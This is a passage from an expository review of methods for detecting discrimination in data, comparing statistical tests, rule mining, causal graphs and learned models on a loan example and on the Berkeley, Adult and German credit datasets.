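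The table shows results for neural networks in the two medical datasets and for logistic regression in the others. The gap is how much the groups differ in the share of truly favourable outcomes that the model identified. Proxy strength is the probability that a classifier trained to predict group membership ranks a random member above a random non-member, so a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the loan example it would be 0.83.

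| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Proxy strength | Original gap | Group absent from training | 20% of favourable labels changed | All favourable labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, women | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult, unmarried people | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime rates, communities classed as non-white | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult, women | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
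| Skin conditions, people with dark skin | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German credit, people of 25 or under | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, African-American defendants | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| US employment data, non-white people | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Wrong labels caused the most discrimination where proxies were strong, because a model can learn to treat a group worse only if the data lets it distinguish that group's members. Where proxies are weak, the wrong labels affect its predictions for everyone. On COMPAS with all the labels changed, logistic regression correctly identified only 22% of the white defendants who did not reoffend, down from 85%, and 7% of the African-American ones, down from 68%. A support vector machine predicted that everybody would reoffend, so its gap between the groups was zero even with all the labels changed.

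Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have overemphasised under-representation. Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group changed the gaps in the table by no more than 0.03. But removing all women from the Adult training data increased the gap from 0.08 to 0.21, and from 0.10 to 0.30 with a third type of model, a random forest. They also suggest that when 20% of a group's favourable labels are wrong, leaving the group out of training may be better than including it. The evidence for this is weak, because the improvement was clearly larger than the variation between repetitions only for unmarried people in Adult.

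The "Data Bias Profile", which a company could publish with its data, combines three measurements. The first is the difference between the groups' shares of the records, and the second is proxy strength. The third is meant to detect wrong labels. It measures how often a classifier ranks someone with a favourable outcome above someone with an unfavourable one, and whether the classifier does so more reliably when the favourable case comes from the advantaged group.

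The profiles were a useful guide in a small trial. The Adult data, with marital status as the protected attribute, had strong proxies and signs of label bias, while the employment data had little of either. As expected from the profiles, removing the feature most closely correlated with the protected attribute greatly reduced the disparities in the Adult data but barely changed them in the employment data.

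The measure of label bias is the least dependable of the three. It barely rose when the researchers corrupted the COMPAS labels. It can also be positive when nothing has been mislabelled. In the loan example it would be 0.23, but it would still be 0.09 if the bank had lent by income alone. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data in which the groups really differ, and they offer no thresholds for any of the three measures.

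## Choices that experts must make before the analysis

Each family of methods requires information that the records do not contain, so experts must supply it before the analysis starts. The table gives this information for the loan example.

| Method | What the expert supplies | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests | Which features to compare with which protected attributes, and which features to hold constant | Compare group with neighbourhood and with income; hold income constant |
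| Classification rules | The list of protected items, and background knowledge if the records omit the group | "Group = B"; 80% of southern applicants belong to B |
| Causal graphs | The order of the variables, and the redlining features | Group comes before neighbourhood and income, and both come before the loan; neighbourhood is redlining |

Some of this is ordinary knowledge that an analyst could easily overlook. Žliobaitė gives the example of a club that accepts only a driving licence as proof of identity, which shuts out visually impaired people because they cannot get one. The club's records might show who had a licence and who got in, but not anyone's eyesight, so an analyst would have to think of visually impaired people to notice the problem.

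The expert also decides which groups to compare. With five ethnic groups, the expert could compare all ten pairs, each group with everyone else, or each of the four minorities with the majority. Žliobaitė, drawing on conversations with legal experts, recommends reporting the largest difference. But in a small dataset, the largest of ten differences will usually look substantial even if all ten are due to chance.

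### Which features to hold constant

In the loan example, four analysts could report four different gaps from the same 1,000 records.

| Features held constant | Remaining gap | What the analyst treats as unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | Differences due to neighbourhood or income |
| Income | 0.18 | Differences due to neighbourhood |
| Neighbourhood | 0.06 | Differences due to income |
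| Both | 0 | Only differences due to group itself |

All four figures are correct. Holding neighbourhood constant, for instance, leaves a six-point gap because A has higher incomes in both places.

Analysts who use a causal graph must still make this choice. Their result is 0.18 if they name neighbourhood as the redlining feature, 0.06 if they name income, and 0 if they name neither.

A lender would naturally prefer the last row of the table, where the gap is zero. That gap shows that the bank treats applicants with the same income and neighbourhood alike, which rules out direct discrimination. It cannot rule out redlining, because comparing applicants within a neighbourhood does not show whether the bank treats neighbourhoods differently. If the bank lent to everyone in the North and nobody in the South, it would approve 80% of A and 20% of B, but the gap within each neighbourhood would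 still be zero. Any lender that decides only by recorded features will show a gap of zero if the analyst holds all of those features constant.

Holding too little constant has the opposite effect. A bank that approved 65% of high-income applicants and 35% of the rest, wherever they lived, would have a six-point gap if the analyst ignored income and no gap if the analyst accounted for it.

With 20 features, there are 1,048,576 possible sets to hold constant, so an analyst has many chances to find one that gives a convenient result. Reporting every result, as Simson and colleagues did with age bands, is less helpful here. Age boundaries are largely arbitrary, so a range of results shows how much the choice of boundary matters. But whether a bank may use neighbourhood is a legal question, which a range from 0 to 0.24 doesn't answer.

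### Combinations that nobody thought to check

An expert looking for proxies usually lists suspicious features, such as postcode or first name, and compares each with the protected attribute. This can miss a proxy made of several features, such as the one in the housing example from the previous section. With 400 people, the counts in that example could be as follows.

| Lives in a house? | Owns the home? | People in A | People in B |
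|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 100 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 100 |
| No | No | 100 | 0 |

Half of the people in houses belong to group A, and so do half of the owners. A chi-square test of group against either feature alone would therefore give a statistic of 0. A test of group against the four combinations of the features would give 400, the maximum for 400 people, because the two features together identify everyone's group.

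Checking 20 features one at a time takes 20 tests, and there are also 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. A computer can run all of these tests in moments, but at the 5% level about 67 of the 1,330 tests on pairs and triples would be significant by chance alone. Stopping at pairs, however, can miss patterns that appear only in sets of three. For example, if group A consisted of everyone who answered "yes" to an even number of three questions, and all combinations of answers were equally common, no single answer or pair of answers would help predict who is in group A.

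Such perfect proxies are probably rare in real data. In the loan example, someone who lives in the North has an 80% chance of belonging to A, and adding a high income raises this only to 86%. An expert who checked neighbourhood alone would have found most of the problem. But nobody can know that a combination adds little without testing it. This is a reason to use a classifier or a rule search to predict group membership instead of relying on a list.

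### Proxies and background knowledge

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, prove that part of this dependence on outside information is unavoidable, at least under a strict definition of a proxy. They use abductive explanations, each of which is a minimal set of an applicant's features that guarantees the decision, whatever the other features are.

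Their background knowledge is a list of statements that hold for all real people, such as "nobody who rents a house belongs to A". A feature is a proxy for group if its value, combined with this knowledge and possibly some facts about other features, makes the group certain. The knowledge and the other facts must not determine the group by themselves, and at least one possible person must fit them all. In the housing example, ownership is a proxy among people who live in houses.

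The theorem is that there is no proxy if the background knowledge does not mention the protected attribute. The proof is that nothing about the attribute can follow from statements that don't mention it. For example, a bank could know everything about how its applicants' homes, incomes and savings relate to one another and still be unable to infer anyone's group.

The proxies still exist, but nobody can find them without information that links features to groups. Ruggieri and colleagues' method likewise requires data on what share of a neighbourhood belongs to the protected group. This information need not come from a human expert. Sonna and Grastien learned these links from the German credit data, which record sex.

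In their main example, one piece of background knowledge changes whether a decision counts as biased. A simple neural network rates Yahya, a male applicant, as a good credit risk. One explanation is that he is older than most applicants, has low savings, wants a short loan for a car and is single. This explanation does not mention sex, so the decision appears unbiased. But the researchers found no single women in the data who wanted a car loan. Once they add this to the background knowledge, the explanation can apply only to men, and they classify the decision as biased.

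That statement is too narrow. The original German file lists no single women at all, possibly because of its coding errors, so being single identifies an applicant as male whatever the loan is for. An analyst who used only the statement about cars would miss the same problem for a single man borrowing to buy a television.

The definition also excludes most of what other researchers call proxies, because it requires a proxy to reveal group membership with certainty. Every row of the loan table contains members of both groups, so neighbourhood and income would not count as proxies, even together.

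A second theorem concerns tests that change an applicant's group and check whether the decision changes. Suppose everyone in the South belonged to group B. A rule refusing all southerners and a rule refusing only southerners in B would then make the same decision about every real applicant. Changing a southerner's group from B to A would change the decision under the second rule but not the first. Sonna and Grastien prove that whenever a proxy exists, there are two rules that make the same decisions about all real people, even though this test classifies one as biased and the other as unbiased.

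They then judge whether Yahya's treatment was fair by comparing him with an older woman who has low savings, wants a short loan and is not single. She also gets a good rating, so they conclude that his treatment was fair despite the bias. This assumes that a single man and a woman who is not single are equally creditworthy. The records do not establish that, so somebody must decide whether they are.

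### Belift, a score that depends on the network

Extended lift compares a group's rate with the rate for everyone in the same context. Mancuhan and Clifton (2014), in *Combating discrimination using Bayesian networks*, extend it to cover redlining features. Their measure, "belift", is calculated for each person:

belift = P(decision | protected, redlining and other features) / P(decision | other features)

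The probabilities come from a Bayesian network, a diagram like a causal graph except that its arrows only have to describe how the features vary together. Mancuhan and Clifton's program learns a network from the records, then makes a copy without the protected attribute or the features directly connected to it, which it treats as redlining features. A belift above 1 means that the protected and redlining features made the decision more likely. The program labels the person a victim if the belift is above 1 and the two probabilities fall on opposite sides of a cutoff such as 50%.

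Žliobaitė objects that users who make different assumptions about how the features interact will build different networks, and so get different scores for the same case. One such case in the loan example is a low-income member of B who lives in the South. The bank refuses 80% of these applicants.

- If the network connects group to both neighbourhood and income, the program removes both. The comparison is with the overall refusal rate of 50%, and belift is 0.80 / 0.50 = 1.60.
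- If the network misses the weaker connection between group and income, the program removes only neighbourhood. The comparison is with the 66.8% refusal rate for low incomes, and belift is 0.80 / 0.668 = 1.20.

The program would not classify this applicant as a victim under the second network, because both probabilities are above 50%, but the case would be borderline under the first. The same records could easily produce either network, because the results of K2, the search algorithm that Mancuhan and Clifton use, depend on the order in which it processes the features.

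With the program, the analyst does not have to list redlining features, but only because it treats every feature closely tied to the group as suspect. In an invented example with ten drivers, it links gender to occupation and therefore removes occupation from the comparison, whether or not an insurer has a good reason to use it. Mancuhan and Clifton leave separating justified from unjustified differences to future work. Clifton (2017), in lecture slides, describes the remaining features as "okay to use", but the strength of a feature's correlation with group does not determine whether it is a fair basis for a decision.

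### Why some choices need human judgement

Experts answer questions of fact and questions of law and morality in these analyses. Better data could show whether homes in the North cost more, so that income affects where people live. But loan records cannot settle whether a bank may refuse people because of where they live, which is a legal and moral question.

Suppose a university accepts 20% of applicants for medicine and 60% for computer science, with the same rates for women and men. If 80% of women and 20% of men apply for medicine, the university will accept 28% of women and 52% of men overall. Most people would accept the choice of subject as an explanation for this gap. They might not if the university had cut places in medicine because it was popular with women, although the admissions figures would look the same. An analysis using belift could not count the choice of subject as an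 explanation in either case, because belift treats a feature correlated with the protected attribute as redlining.

The law may allow some uses of a feature and not others. EU law requires a practice to be appropriate and necessary, so a lender might be entitled to consider income but not to demand three times the income that a loan requires. If experts labelled income "justified" in the software, both policies would count as justified.

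These are good reasons to leave the decision with people, but not necessarily with the lender's own statistician. An expert who has already seen the results can choose features that produce the result they prefer. Committing to a list of justified features, with reasons, before running the analysis would prevent this and let a court examine the choice.

### Predicting risk without naming a group

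Some researchers try to reduce what the expert has to supply. Without needing to know which groups are vulnerable, Dai, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely a dataset is to produce biased models in *Assessing the Risk of Discriminatory Bias in Classification Datasets*. Their method also accepts numeric features, so no one has to divide ages or incomes into categories first. Ceccon and colleagues' Data Bias Profile still requires someone to name a protected attribute.

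Dai and colleagues generated artificial datasets with 2,000 to 20,000 records, up to 50 features and two to ten possible outcomes. They added bias against people in particular regions of the data, such as those with certain ranges of values on several features, rather than against a named group. They then described each dataset by general properties, such as how much the outcomes overlap, and trained programs to predict three bias scores from those properties. They conclude that the properties can provide an early warning that takes little computation.

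Dai and colleagues' supplementary analysis gives reason for caution about one of the three scores, which they call group fairness. The program predicted this score mainly from the average share of a decision tree's endpoints that belong to each outcome. If every outcome has an endpoint, that average is one divided by the number of outcomes. It is therefore 0.5 for any yes-or-no decision, so it could not help to distinguish one lender's records from another's. When the researchers removed this property, the error rose by only 1.2%, but the program switched to a measure of how varied the outcomes are, which also depends on the number of outcomes. The program used a wider mix of properties to predict the other two scores.

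Even after an accurate warning, someone would still have to find out who the disadvantaged people were, whether the law protected them and whether the bank had a good reason for its decisions. If the loan records had no group column, the method would give the records the same risk score whether the people in the South were mostly from group B or an even mixture of groups.

### Replacing the graph with a trained model

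*FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does not require the user to supply a causal graph. FairPFN is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, that makes predictions from tables. The researchers trained it on data from about 1.5 million artificial causal models, each with a two-valued protected attribute that influenced other features and the outcome. They generated the outcomes again without that influence and trained FairPFN to predict the new outcomes from the biased data. Given a real table, FairPFN estimates what the outcomes would have been if the protected attribute had had no effect.

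They first tested it on 600 artificial datasets whose true causes they knew. On 40% of these, no rival method did better on fairness or accuracy without doing worse on the other, even though some rivals had information about the true causes. The remaining effect of the protected attribute was usually close to zero. Larger effects, up to 0.2 in either direction, occurred mostly in datasets with fewer than 250 records.

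On law school admissions data and the Adult dataset, the protected attribute's average effect on FairPFN's predictions was below 0.01. This is weaker evidence than the tests on artificial data, because nobody knows the true causes in either dataset. To calculate the effect, Robertson and colleagues had to assume a causal graph for each dataset, a step FairPFN is meant to make unnecessary.

Some assumptions that users once had to make are now built into the training data. FairPFN assumes that no other variable in the data causes the protected attribute. In the loan example, three graphs fit the records equally well, but only one shows group as having no causes, so this assumption alone would identify the right graph. The assumption is reasonable for a group people are born into, but less so for marital status or religion. When it is false, FairPFN behaves like an ordinary classifier and may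 leave the discrimination in place.

The user must still choose the protected attribute, and FairPFN handles only one at a time. On the law school data, it reduced the influence of race on its predictions but made them more strongly correlated with sex.

FairPFN also has no way to exempt justified features. In the loan example, it would aim to remove the whole gap of 0.24, including the 0.06 due to income. Robertson and colleagues suggest that a future version could remove only chosen paths, which an expert would have to select. Because FairPFN produces corrected predictions and doesn't explain how the bias arose, it is more useful for making new decisions than for finding out what a bank did wrong.

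### Asking language models about causes

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how education, work and income affect one another, so they might supply the causal knowledge that an expert would otherwise provide. Zanna and Sano (2025) tested this in *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, using artificial data modelled on the Adult dataset. They built a graph with 15 variables and 28 arrows, including direct arrows from sex and race to income, and added noise, wrong labels and a hidden common cause.

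Their method queries a language model about whether one variable causes another, starting with the most promising pairs. It ranks the pairs by their statistical association, the model's confidence and how often they have already been queried. The table compares the method with two simpler ways of querying a language model and with PC and GES, which learn graphs from data. The figures are averages over four datasets, rounded to whole arrows.

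| Method | Arrows proposed | True arrows found, of 28 | Variables with an arrow straight to income |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 33 | 12 | None of sex, race and age |
| GES | 44 | 16 | None of sex, race and age |
| Language model, every pair | 69 | 23 | Sex, race and, wrongly, age |
| Language model, one variable at a time | 64 | 21 | Sex, race and, wrongly, age |
| Zanna and Sano's method | 17 | 13 | Sex and race |

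Their method produced the fewest false claims, but it missed more than half of the true arrows. Zanna and Sano also tried many settings and reported those that scored best against the true graph, which no real auditor could do. They based that graph on earlier fairness research, so a language model could do well by repeating researchers' common assumptions. Zanna and Sano warn that such models may also repeat stereotypes, and that practitioners should check any proposed link before drawing conclusions about discrimination.

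A causal graph can be mostly right and still lead to the wrong conclusion about discrimination. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) asked a language model for three complete graphs at a time, had it merge the best two and then told it to correct the result. They tested this method on a medical graph with 11 variables and 19 arrows, in which sex affects brain volume and brain volume affects a cognitive test score. On average, it produced more accurate graphs than asking about pairs of variables or about one variable at a time.

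It nevertheless found no effect of sex on the test score in any of its five runs. In four of them, the final graph had no arrows from sex. The model had usually included some at first but tended to delete them when prompted to remove weakly justified arrows. Losing the arrow from sex to brain volume counts as one mistake in 19 by the usual measure of accuracy, but it removes the entire effect that a fairness audit is meant to detect. Across all three ways of prompting the model, 12 of 15 runs gave the wrong conclusion, and one of these reversed the direction of the effect.

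Nagesh and colleagues studied only one path in one graph, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from July 2024. Current models may do much better. The results still suggest an easy precaution, which is to ask separately about every arrow from the protected attribute and to require a reason for leaving one out.

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) sets an easier task. The user names the protected attribute, and the language model assigns each of the other variables a role in Plečko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model, such as confounder or mediator, and puts the outcomes in order. A fixed procedure then draws all the arrows. The paper tests five language models on 12 graphs and lists each graph's variables in five different orders, because an answer based on causal knowledge should not depend on the order.

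In the loan example, a language model might correctly identify that group affects neighbourhood and income, and that both affect the loan. If prompted, it would also generate an opinion on whether the bank may lawfully consider neighbourhood. An auditor who adopted that opinion would be making the same choice as one who consulted a lawyer, and would have to defend it in the same way.

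## What the methods say about the same datasets

When two methods disagree about the same records, they may measure different things, or one of them may be wrong. Researchers have analyzed three datasets with several methods, and the results include both kinds of disagreement. The oldest dataset covers university admissions from 1973.

### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

For autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, decided on 12,763 applications for graduate study. It admitted 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, calculated that Berkeley admitted 277 fewer women than it would have at equal rates. The chi-square statistic was 110.8, and the outcome ratio was 0.78, just below four-fifths.

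Individual departments made most of the admissions decisions, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the departments responsible for the overall shortfall of women. Of the 85 departments they could test, only four had a statistically significant shortfall of women, with a combined shortfall of 26, while six had a significant shortfall of men, with a combined shortfall of 64.

*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998), an extract from a statistics textbook, gives the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of the applications.

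| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% of 825 | 82% of 108 |
| B | 63% of 560 | 68% of 25 |
| C | 37% of 325 | 34% of 593 |
| D | 33% of 417 | 35% of 375 |
| E | 28% of 191 | 24% of 393 |
| F | 6% of 373 | 7% of 341 |
| All six | 45% of 2,691 | 30% of 1,835 |

Women had higher admission rates than men in four of the six departments and only slightly lower rates in the other two. But half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, while 93% of the women applied to the other four. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within the separate groups.

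To combine the departments without this distortion, Bickel and colleagues multiplied each department's overall admission rate by the number of women who had applied there. This gave an expected total of 1,433 women admitted, while Berkeley had actually admitted 1,493. A difference of that size would occur by chance about three times in 1,000. They found no significant difference in any of the four previous years.

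The size of women's advantage in these figures depends on how the departments are weighted. Freedman and colleagues weight the six departments by their total applicants, which gives admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. Almost all of that difference comes from department A, where only 108 women applied. If each department had admitted women at its rate for men, 30.2% of the women would have got in, compared with the 30.4% who did.

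The three families of methods give consistent results for these six departments. A test of outcomes finds a gap of 14 percentage points between men's and women's admission rates. In rule mining, women have an extended lift of 1.14 for refusal overall, but at most 1.02 within any one department. In a causal graph where sex affects the choice of department and both can affect admission, there is almost no direct effect against women, and the gap arises through the choice of department.

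### Whether the choice of department excuses the gap

Bickel and colleagues concluded that Berkeley had not discriminated against women applicants. People who accept this reasoning treat department as a justified feature, because applicants choose where to apply, each department selects from its own pool, and no admissions committee can correct for what happens in another department.

The opposing view is that the disadvantage reaches women through department, as it does through neighbourhood in the loan example. Bickel and colleagues provide much of the evidence for this view. They write that women's upbringing and education had "shunted" them towards fields that were more crowded, had less funding and often led to worse jobs. Departments that required more mathematics were generally easier to enter, and girls had received less preparation in the subject.

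Part of this dispute is about who is responsible. On these figures, a complaint against the admissions committees would fail, but a complaint against the university's allocation of places might succeed. Berkeley could defend the allocation, for example by pointing out that humanities students took longer to finish and so left fewer places for newcomers. The admissions table doesn't include the data needed to judge that defence.

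Bickel and colleagues assumed that the men and women applying to each department were equally qualified. If only exceptionally good women applied to engineering, equal admission rates there could conceal discrimination.

An associate dean at Berkeley feared a lawsuit over these figures and asked Bickel to analyse the data. Many textbooks say the university was sued, but *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016), a post on the Refsmmat Report blog, found no such case.

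### A causal network built from time order

Bonchi, Hajian and colleagues (2015), in *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination*, repeat the story of the lawsuit and use the Berkeley data to argue that methods based on correlation give false alarms. Their alternative draws on the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who proposed that a cause must come before its effect and make it more likely. They build a network in four steps:

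1. The analyst cuts numeric features into categories. The program then turns every value into a separate yes-or-no variable, so "female" and "male" are two variables.
2. The analyst sorts the features into levels by time. The program allows arrows only within a level or from an earlier level to a later one. In the Adult dataset, sex, race, age and native country come first, then education and family status, then work, then income.
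3. The program deletes every arrow whose cause does not make its effect more likely, keeping only those where P(effect | cause) > P(effect | no cause).
4. From the remaining arrows, the program looks for the set with the highest value of log-likelihood − (log s / 2) × parameters, where s is the number of records. As with GES, the score penalises complexity.

Each arrow's weight is P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause). The program scores a group by starting many random walks from that group's variable. Each walk follows arrows, choosing heavier ones more often, until it reaches the favourable or the unfavourable decision. A walk that reaches a dead end starts again. The discrimination score is the share of walks that end at the unfavourable decision. The share of those walks that pass through a justified feature measures how much that feature explains. For people with several traits, the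 program uses a version of PageRank, the web-search algorithm, that starts from all of those traits.

In the loan example, members of B are more likely to live in the South and to have a low income, and both make refusal more likely. Step 3 deletes any arrow from these variables to approval. Every walk from B therefore ends in refusal, so B scores 1, although the bank approves 38% of B's members.

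A much smaller disparity could produce the same score. Suppose a lender's records contained only the group and decision for each of a million applicants, with approval rates of 50.25% for A and 49.75% for B. The arrow from B to refusal would remain after step 4 because there are so many records, and B would again score 1. Bonchi and colleagues present their "very strong, almost binary, signals" as an advantage, but the score mainly reflects the direction of a disadvantage and depends little on its size.

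The measure of explanation works better in this case. If the program kept only the true arrows, a quarter of the walks from B would pass through low income, and income accounts for a quarter of the gap (0.06 of 0.24). The two figures match only because income and neighbourhood have equal effects on approval. A walk that reaches "low income" can only continue to refusal, even if income hardly affected approval.

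In the network for the Berkeley data, no arrow led directly from "female" to refusal. Every walk between the two passed through department C, D, E or F, so the explained share was 1. This counts as a justification only because Bonchi and colleagues had classed department as a legitimate factor.

They contrast this result with a difference of 0.133 between women's and men's refusal rates, which they attribute to the rule-based approach. The comparison is unfair because rule mining can add department to a rule's conditions, and the disparity then almost disappears. Their table also omits 40 of the men whom department B admitted, and including them raises the difference to 0.142.

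A more serious weakness is that step 3 uses only the overall association. Women's overall admission rate was lower than men's, so the program deletes any arrow from "female" to admission before accounting for departments. The network can therefore show that an apparent bias against women disappears within departments, but it can never show a direct bias in their favour.

### Adult: different questions and a few real conflicts

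*A framework for benchmarking discrimination-aware models in machine learning* (Cardoso, Meira and colleagues, 2019) reports a gap of 0.19 between men and women in the Adult dataset. The table shows this figure next to the causal results.

| Method | Result for women | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome gap | 0.19 | The whole difference in the share earning over $50,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, direct effect | 0.025 | The part that does not pass through other features |
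| Zhang and colleagues, indirect effect | 0.175 | The part that passes through marital status |
| Binkytė and colleagues, indirect effect | −0.003 to 0.184 with PC and FCI | The redlining part, under different graphs |
| Bonchi and colleagues, discrimination score | 0.98, against 0 for men | The share of walks that end at low income |

The outcome gap and the small direct effect are compatible, because most of the gap could arise through other features. The score of 0.98 is compatible with both, because it includes walks that reach low income directly and walks that reach it through marital status. Researchers who agreed on every figure could still disagree about whether marital status is an acceptable explanation, because that is a question of law and policy.

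Other conflicts are about facts. Using the PC algorithm, Zhang and colleagues found a direct effect of sex on income, but Binkytė and colleagues did not. *Causal Humility* (2026) also found a direct arrow with PC, along with several indirect paths, while FCI left the relationship unresolved. These results cannot all be right unless "direct" only means "not through the features each study included".

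The results for race also conflict. Black people score 0.994 in Bonchi and colleagues' network, but one of the graphs in *Causal Humility* has no directed path from race to income. That paper recommends reporting such a result as "no race-related causal pathway was identified under this specification", which is much weaker than claiming race has no effect.

Bonchi and colleagues also report that rule mining misses the disadvantage of Black people when the minimum support is above 10%. The threshold causes this, because Black people with low incomes make up 8.4% of the records. The thresholds of 1% or less that Ruggieri and colleagues used would include them. The rule has only one condition, so it would be easy to find even in a long list.

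### German credit: conflicting results from faulty records

Studies of the German credit data disagree more sharply.

| Method | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Criado and colleagues' tests | Foreign workers are less likely to be good risks |
| Ruggieri and colleagues' mined rules | Bad ratings are common in some small groups of older people and of women who are not single |
| Bonchi and colleagues' network | Score of 0.86 for people over 52.6, 0.79 for single men, 0.29 for women who are not single and 0.19 for people of 30.2 or under; foreign workers have no links |
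| Binkytė-Sadauskienė and colleagues' graphs | Sex has no effect with GES and a total effect of up to 0.074 with PC |

Some of these results are compatible. For example, women might do well overall but badly in a few small groups. The network's favourable score for younger people is harder to reconcile with Ceccon and colleagues' figures, in which 58% of people aged 25 or under were good risks, compared with 73% of older people. The two studies divide age differently, which may explain part of the conflict.

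Following chains of arrows could also produce this result. Being under 30 might make a skilled job more likely, and a skilled job might make repayment more likely, even if people under 30 still repaid less often for other reasons. A walk through "skilled job" would then count in young people's favour.

The larger problem is that the widely used file has "severe errors in the coding information", according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), which provides a corrected version. The statistician Ulrike Grömping published a correction in 2019.

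*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, explains that the old documentation for a dataset of a German bank's borrowers reversed the code for foreign workers. The documentation implied that fewer than 5% of the borrowers were German. The few dozen people whom earlier researchers took for Germans were the foreign workers.

The correction reverses Criado and colleagues' only finding on these data, because the foreign workers were more likely to be good risks. It also affects an example from Bonchi and colleagues, who report bad ratings for 31% of "foreign workers" and 6% of everyone else, and criticise correlation-based methods for treating this difference as discrimination. With the code corrected, the foreign workers have the 6% rate. The figures are approximate because the counts in Bonchi and colleagues' table do not add up.

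The survey says the error does not affect numerical results, apart from explanations and exploratory analysis. But a study of discrimination has to identify who is worse off, and using this label would identify the wrong group. The error may matter less when comparing the accuracy of classifiers.

The error in the code for sex cannot be corrected, because the file combines sex with marital status and uses one code for both women who are not single and single men. Earlier researchers read this code as covering only the women. Their results for "women who are not single", including the mined rules and the network's score of 0.29, therefore describe a mixture of women and men in unknown proportions.

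The category read as single men must also be wrong, because single men are under the other code. This undermines both the network's score of 0.79 for single men and Sonna and Grastien's example of Yahya, whose sex they inferred from his being single.

Researchers kept using the sex variable after the correction appeared. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) still lists sex as a protected attribute in the German data. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* advises treating any experiment that extracts sex from this file as "noisy at best".

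Everyone in the file received a loan between 1973 and 1975, and the label records whether they repaid it on time. Because the data contain no refusals, a high share of bad ratings in a group does not show that the bank treated the group badly. It could even suggest that the bank was more lenient with that group. In the corrected data, foreign workers repaid more reliably than other borrowers, as they would tend to if the bank had held them to a stricter standard. But the same pattern could arise if the foreign workers who applied were unusually careful borrowers.

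The sample also contains a far higher share of bad loans than the bank really had, which exaggerates differences between groups. Suppose 2% of one group and 4% of another failed to repay, and the sample included these borrowers at ten times the rate of other borrowers. The rates in the sample would be 17% and 29%, widening the gap from two percentage points to 12.

### Why agreement does not settle the matter

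The error about foreign workers shows that different methods can produce the same wrong result. Criado and colleagues' tests and the comparison of rates in Bonchi and colleagues' paper both indicated a disadvantage for foreign workers because both relied on the same reversed code for foreign-worker status. Using more methods with that code would not have corrected the error.

A biased outcome variable can mislead every method in the same way. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* points out that the COMPAS data measure reoffending by recording who was arrested again. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will appear to reoffend more often than people elsewhere who behave the same way.

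Disagreement between methods is also hard to interpret. Nobody can tell whether the score of 0.994 for Black people in Adult is a correct detection or a false alarm, because there is no independent record of how much race affected those incomes. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a study of how to audit language models, describes the same problem with real answers, which have no "ground truth" for checking a method's warnings. To measure error rates, researchers need data to which they have added the discrimination themselves.

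### Simulations with known discrimination

*LLM GerryMandering* starts with answers that three language models gave while playing invented people. It rebuilds the answers from group averages plus realistic variation, then shifts them by a known amount for a few combinations of traits. Each method is run on unshifted data to measure how often it raises at least one false alarm, and on shifted data to measure what share of the shifts it finds and what share of its warnings are correct.

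These combinations of traits resemble the subgroups in rule mining, so the design would suit lending records too. A researcher could shuffle group membership among similar applicants to remove any existing discrimination, then lower the approval rate for a chosen subgroup.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses artificial data to separate a proxy's presence from its use. The proxy is a feature, X₃, whose correlation with the protected attribute the researcher can vary from 0 to 1. In one version of the data, the outcome depends on X₁ + X₂ + X₃, so a model trained on it learns to use X₃. In the other, the outcome depends only on X₁ + X₂. A test of correlation between features and group would flag X₃ in both versions, although X₃ affects the outcome only in the first.

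Zanna and Sano's artificial version of the Adult dataset has planted causal arrows, so it can be used to check the graphs that algorithms infer from data. Almost two-thirds of the arrows that the PC and GES algorithms proposed were false, and both algorithms missed the planted direct arrows from sex and race to income.

Cardoso and colleagues learned a network from each of three real datasets and generated new records after reducing the disadvantaged group's chance of a favourable outcome. In a hypothetical example, reducing that chance from 20% to 10% widens the gap between the groups from 17 to 27 percentage points. They were comparing ways to remove bias, but one result is relevant to detection. They trained decision trees on the altered records without the protected attribute, then measured the gap between the groups in the trees' predictions for the people in the original data.

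| Bias added | Adult, sex | COMPAS, race | Dutch census, sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.162 | 0.121 | 0.322 |
| 50% | 0.581 | 0.123 | 0.393 |
| 100% | 0.602 | 0.124 | 0.677 |

On COMPAS, the predictions barely changed even when the maximum bias was added, because the program kept learning similar decision trees. An auditor who looked only at the classifier would have missed the added bias.

No study appears to have tested all three families on the same planted discrimination. The loan example can serve as a very small benchmark, because its lending rule is known. The table compares four versions:

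- **Redlining:** the original example.
- **Income only:** the bank approves 65% of high-income applicants and 35% of the rest.
- **Open bias:** the bank ignores neighbourhood but approves 74% of high-income and 44% of low-income applicants in A, against 56% and 26% in B.
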